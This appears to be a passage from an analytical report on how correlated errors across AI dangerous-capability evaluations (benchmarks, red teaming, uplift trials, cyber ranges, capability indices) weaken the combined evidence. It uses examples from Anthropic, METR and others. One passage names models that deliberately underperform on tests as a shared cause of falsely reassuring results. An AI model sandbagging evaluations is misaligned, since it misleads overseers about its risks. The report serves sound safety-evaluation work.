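| Correlation between errors | Combined ratio | Chance of danger after three positives | Chance of danger after three negatives |
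|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 69% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 4 | 31% | 2.7% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes more than two-thirds of the combined ratio. If the tests were independent, all three would give false alarms for only 0.8% of safe models, so a small chance of a shared false alarm can exceed that rate.

The last column applies to tests meant to rule out danger. Each test misses 20% of dangerous models, so a negative result divides the odds of danger by four. If the tests repeat one another, the chance of danger after three negatives is about sixteen times what it would be if they were independent. A developer that adds safeguards whenever the chance exceeds 1% would add them in the last two rows but not in the first two, although the test results are the same.

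As with averages, the correlation that matters is the one between the tests' errors, not between their results.

Several dangerous-capability tests can come back negative for the same reason. A weak harness lowers every score, and so does a model that refuses dangerous requests or deliberately underperforms. To avoid refusals, Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, with the safeguards removed, but this can introduce another shared error. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the higher weapons threshold, partly because red teamers found weak ideas and poor strategic judgment. It also suspected that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version the red teamers had used. More red teamers would not have corrected this error, because they would all have tested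 the same version.

Outside assessments can overlap with a company's own, too. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 in the same card relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. Treating its agreement with Anthropic as independent confirmation would partly count the same evidence twice. The new evidence came from the few tests METR ran itself, in which the model did worse than experts at open-ended research and conceptual argument.

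### How much do the tests overlap?

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. Across the ten models tested, the first principal component explained 95.25% of the variance in scores. If the scores were standardised, the mean correlation between tasks was about 0.95, and the 23 tasks provided as much evidence as 1.05 unrelated ones.

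Ten models is a small sample, but chance can't explain this result. With ten models and 23 unrelated tasks, the first component would typically explain only about a quarter of the variance. The models' wide range of ability is a bigger concern. They run from specialised models with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, so almost any test would separate the strongest from the weakest. If the variance in ability were a tenth as large, a correlation of 0.95 would fall to about 0.66. A developer judging its newest model usually compares it with others of similar strength, and the tests probably overlap less for that purpose than the 95% suggests.

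The audit also found that tests can rank models differently for reasons unrelated to ability. In two pairs of similar tasks, the rankings of the ten models had Kendall correlations of 0.29 and 0.24. A correlation of 0.29 means that two tasks put about 64% of the pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated tasks. Berriche and colleagues attribute the low correlations largely to scoring rules, such as whether a partly correct answer earns credit. A big gap between weak and strong models can account for most of the variance even when tests rank the models in between differently.

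Some of the faults would make a capable model look harmless. One benchmark's software stopped reading a model's output at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 produced a line break before giving any answer. Fixing this and related settings raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 percentage points. If a developer ran all its dangerous-capability tests with the same faulty software, every result could be wrongly reassuring.

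The benchmarks also share a gap, since none of their tasks requires breaking into a system. In four of the eight, more than 95% of the questions test knowledge, and the others involve analysis such as rating a vulnerability or identifying an attacker. Agreement among all 23 would therefore be weak evidence about whether a model could break into a system.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how much safety benchmarks overlap with general capability. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of twelve ordinary benchmarks, which explained 70.8% of the variance, and correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, two tests of how well models satisfy human preferences. The ordinary benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.68 with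 one another, so these two "alignment" tests looked much like additional capability tests.

Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, they found a strongly negative correlation between these scores and general capability. More capable models therefore know more dangerous things. WMDP can still be a good test, because danger may really rise with general ability. But an analyst who has already used a general index to estimate the danger learns little more from a WMDP score unless it is higher or lower than the index predicts.

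### Anthropic's index and its slope ratio

Anthropic uses its version of the ECI, the AECI, to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. The April system card describes a fit to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and keeps only models that set a new record. It then fits one straight line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

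Anthropic tried three breakpoints for Claude Mythos Preview and reported ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the card, lists the slopes in points per year.

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Anthropic's threshold is met when AI doubles the pace, so the choice of breakpoint alone can put the ratio above or below it. All three ratios depend on the score of one new model, so they are not independent confirmations. The most recent breakpoint gives the largest ratio and is the most sensitive to error. If two models two months apart define the later line, a 3-point error in the newer model's score changes the slope by 18 points a year, more than the entire earlier slope. If they are eight months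 apart, the same error changes it by 4.5 points a year.

Few benchmarks in the AECI were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and the published error bars probably understate the uncertainty. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, results from such subsamples vary only half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. The AECI isn't a simple average, but its error bars are probably too narrow for the same reason. They also leave out any error that all the benchmarks share.

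Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after Mythos Preview, made a general acceleration look less likely. By Anthropic's figures, it was only 1.0 points above the earlier trend, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* takes this as a sign that Mythos was above trend because it was larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump, also considers whether Anthropic had tuned Mythos to its internal benchmarks. Opus 4.7 is good evidence against a change that improved every new Claude model equally, but weaker evidence about the frontier because it didn't set a record.

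By September, Anthropic had changed its interpretation. Mythos 5.1 had an AECI of 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0, and was about as far above the old trend as the other recent Mythos models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump that left the slope unchanged. Two months later, in an assessment of the company that also covered internal models, METR rejected the explanation of a one-time jump without a change in slope.

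### Were the four reasons independent?

In April, Anthropic gave what it called four independent reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace:

- Staff told interviewers that the main advances came from people, without much help from AI.
- The slope measures the help that earlier models gave in building Mythos Preview, not what Mythos Preview itself can do.
- Staff reported being about four times as productive with the model, which Anthropic estimated would less than double overall progress.
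- Early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to be exaggerated.

The point about timing is a reason not to judge Mythos Preview by the slope, but it provides no evidence about what caused the change. The other three reasons all depend on Anthropic's staff judging how much AI contributed to their work. If staff tend to give themselves too much credit, the interviews and the review of discoveries will both understate AI's role. The survey could overstate it, since METR suspects that staff overestimated their productivity gain. That error would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion. So these three reasons overlap, though they wouldn't necessarily all be wrong together.

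How much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress is also uncertain. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take about ten times the productivity gain staff had reported, or roughly 40-fold. Staff later informally reported a 12-fold gain, which is far below that figure but above Cotra's estimate of about 10-fold. In its November assessment, METR credited AI with much of Anthropic's acceleration, which Anthropic had not done in April.

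In a separate survey, 1 of 18 staff said Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, another set of notes on the card. If the 18 answers were independent, the 95% interval for the share of staff who would agree would still run from almost zero to 27%. But colleagues who use the same model on similar work probably make some of the same errors.

### A general index as an early trigger

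A general index costs less than an uplift trial, so a developer can use it to decide which models need full testing. Anthropic's policy has a similar trigger, requiring a new discussion of risk when a model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks remained low. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise began its discussion of risk by stating that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5.

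In the following example, hazardous ability has a correlation of 0.8 with the index, both are normally distributed, and the most hazardous tenth of models are above the threshold.

| Models sent for full testing | Dangerous models missed | Share of tested models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% on the index | 44% | 56% |
| Top 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Top 50% | 2% | 20% |

A trigger set at the index score where danger becomes likely would miss almost half of the dangerous models. A useful trigger has to be set much lower, and most of the models it flags will not be dangerous. If hazardous ability correlated with the index at only 0.5, testing the models in the top 30% of the index would miss 35% of the dangerous ones instead of 10%.

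Specialised models are the most likely to have dangerous capabilities that a general index misses. The general ECI, for example, could have misranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on a danger that depends on software skill. Rankings also differ slightly between the AECI and Anthropic's CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose real engineering problems from a snapshot of the company's code and messages. Mythos 5.1 scored 1.3 points higher than Opus 5 on the AECI but slightly lower on CoBench. Anthropic suspects a quirk of CoBench, because staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for such work. The 1.3-point gap is also small compared with the AECI's error bars.

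An alarm from a general index needs a follow-up because the index can detect a change without identifying the danger. Anthropic introduced the slope ratio to detect AI-driven research, and decided that the jump with Mythos Preview had another cause. The jump was a false alarm about AI-driven research, but the same model was much better at cyberattacks, which led Anthropic to restrict its release.

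### Limits based on loss or several measures

In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based on loss. Each company would agree not to pass a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Loss is useful as an early trigger because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan notes that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

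A limit on loss alone would have missed a lot, though, including the almost three years of gains from later training that Mowshowitz inferred from OpenAI's figures. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already made a similar criticism of laws that focus on the scale of pretraining, as companies were turning to reasoning models.

A limit can also weaken the measure it uses. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan argues that capping pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Loss would then stay within the limit while ability rose, and past data relating the two would no longer apply.

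Using several measures helps if they fail for different reasons. Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements alongside loss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Computing power may be the easiest of these for outsiders to check. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company's view that it is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

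These measures cover different stages of development, so a training method that leaves loss unchanged might still show up in computing power use. But if each company calculates all of its own figures, those figures share a source of error, and the company has an interest in the result. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. They could check for such errors, which adding another company-reported measure would not do.

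### Evidence from trials and simulated attacks

The most useful addition to a set of benchmarks is often evidence that doesn't share their sources of error. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and some without. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

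Leaked questions and faulty answer-reading software can't explain that result, since the novices had to do the work by hand. But a trial has its own weaknesses, including its size. Suppose the two groups were equal in size and 20% of novices would succeed without AI. If AI raised this to 40%, the trial would have about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. A null result would then be about 4.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate. A trial of this size can rule out less when the task is harder. If AI raised the rate from 5% to 10%, also a doubling, the trial would detect it only about one time in five, and a null result would be only 1.2 times as likely if AI made no difference.

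The tested models also date from mid-2025, and Anthropic now considers its strongest models to be above the lower weapons threshold. The trial is therefore better evidence that high benchmark scores did not automatically lead to practical help in 2025 than evidence that today's models are safe.

Simulated attacks add similar evidence in cybersecurity. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described a much harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack, and this one was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, while the earlier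 GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

A general index would have given little warning of such a sharp change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. At the recent pace, that difference is about three and a half months of progress. The change may have been so sharp because an attack needs many steps in a row. If an attack takes 20 steps, raising a model's probability of completing each one from 80% to 99% raises its overall success rate from about 1% to 82%.

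Runs of the range test also share sources of error. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, the network had no active defenders, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. More runs on the same network reduce the effect of luck but don't change these conditions. Anthropic had the same problem when it gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Almost every success used the same two bugs, so Anthropic repeated the test without them. Mythos Preview still beat earlier models, and Anthropic counted four distinct bugs that the model could exploit. Those four bugs are better evidence of the breadth of its ability than the 250 attempts.

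Separate evidence can also narrow a claim. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a step-change in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The model's 5.8-point lead over the AECI trend equals about five months of progress at the earlier pace. That is close to the jump in exploitation, but a general index couldn't have shown that the two skills might have moved differently.

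### Choosing tests whose errors differ

An analyst can compare the main kinds of evidence by listing what could make each one wrong.

| Evidence | Could make danger look too low | Could make danger look too high |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmarks | Faulty software, weak prompts | Leaked questions, test-targeted training |
| Expert red teaming | A weaker version of the model, too little time | Experts filling gaps with their own knowledge |
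| Trials with novices | Few participants, outdated models | A simulation easier than the real task |
| Simulated networks | Poor tools for the model | No defenders, extra access |
| General index | A specialised dangerous skill | Strength in harmless subjects |

The following procedure uses such a list to choose tests and combine their results.

1. Describe the threshold as something a person or model would have to do, step by step. Before running any test, estimate how often models above and below the threshold would pass it.
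2. For every planned test, record the source of the questions, the software, the grader, the version of the model and the organisation running it. Treat tests that share several of these as one group.
3. Estimate the overlap within each group from models whose ability is already known, such as old models that are clearly below the threshold. If there are too few, use a range of correlations, as in the first table of this section.
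4. Choose the next test by how much it would add to the results already in hand, not by its accuracy alone. Suppose three overlapping benchmarks have raised the chance of danger from 10% to 31%. A fourth that repeats them would leave it at 31%, even with a likelihood ratio of 4. A positive result from a trial with a ratio of only 2.5 but independent errors would raise it to 53%.
5. If the results are reassuring, try to undo the most likely shared cause. A second team could try to get more out of the model with its own software and prompts, or fine-tune the model on similar tasks before testing it.
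6. Calculate the chance of danger for both the lowest and the highest plausible correlation. If the decision is the same, more tests of the same kind are a waste of money. If it differs, apply the safeguards while running a different kind of test. Anthropic did something close to this with Mythos 5.1, giving it broader biological safeguards than weaker models had, although it had concluded that the model was below the higher threshold.
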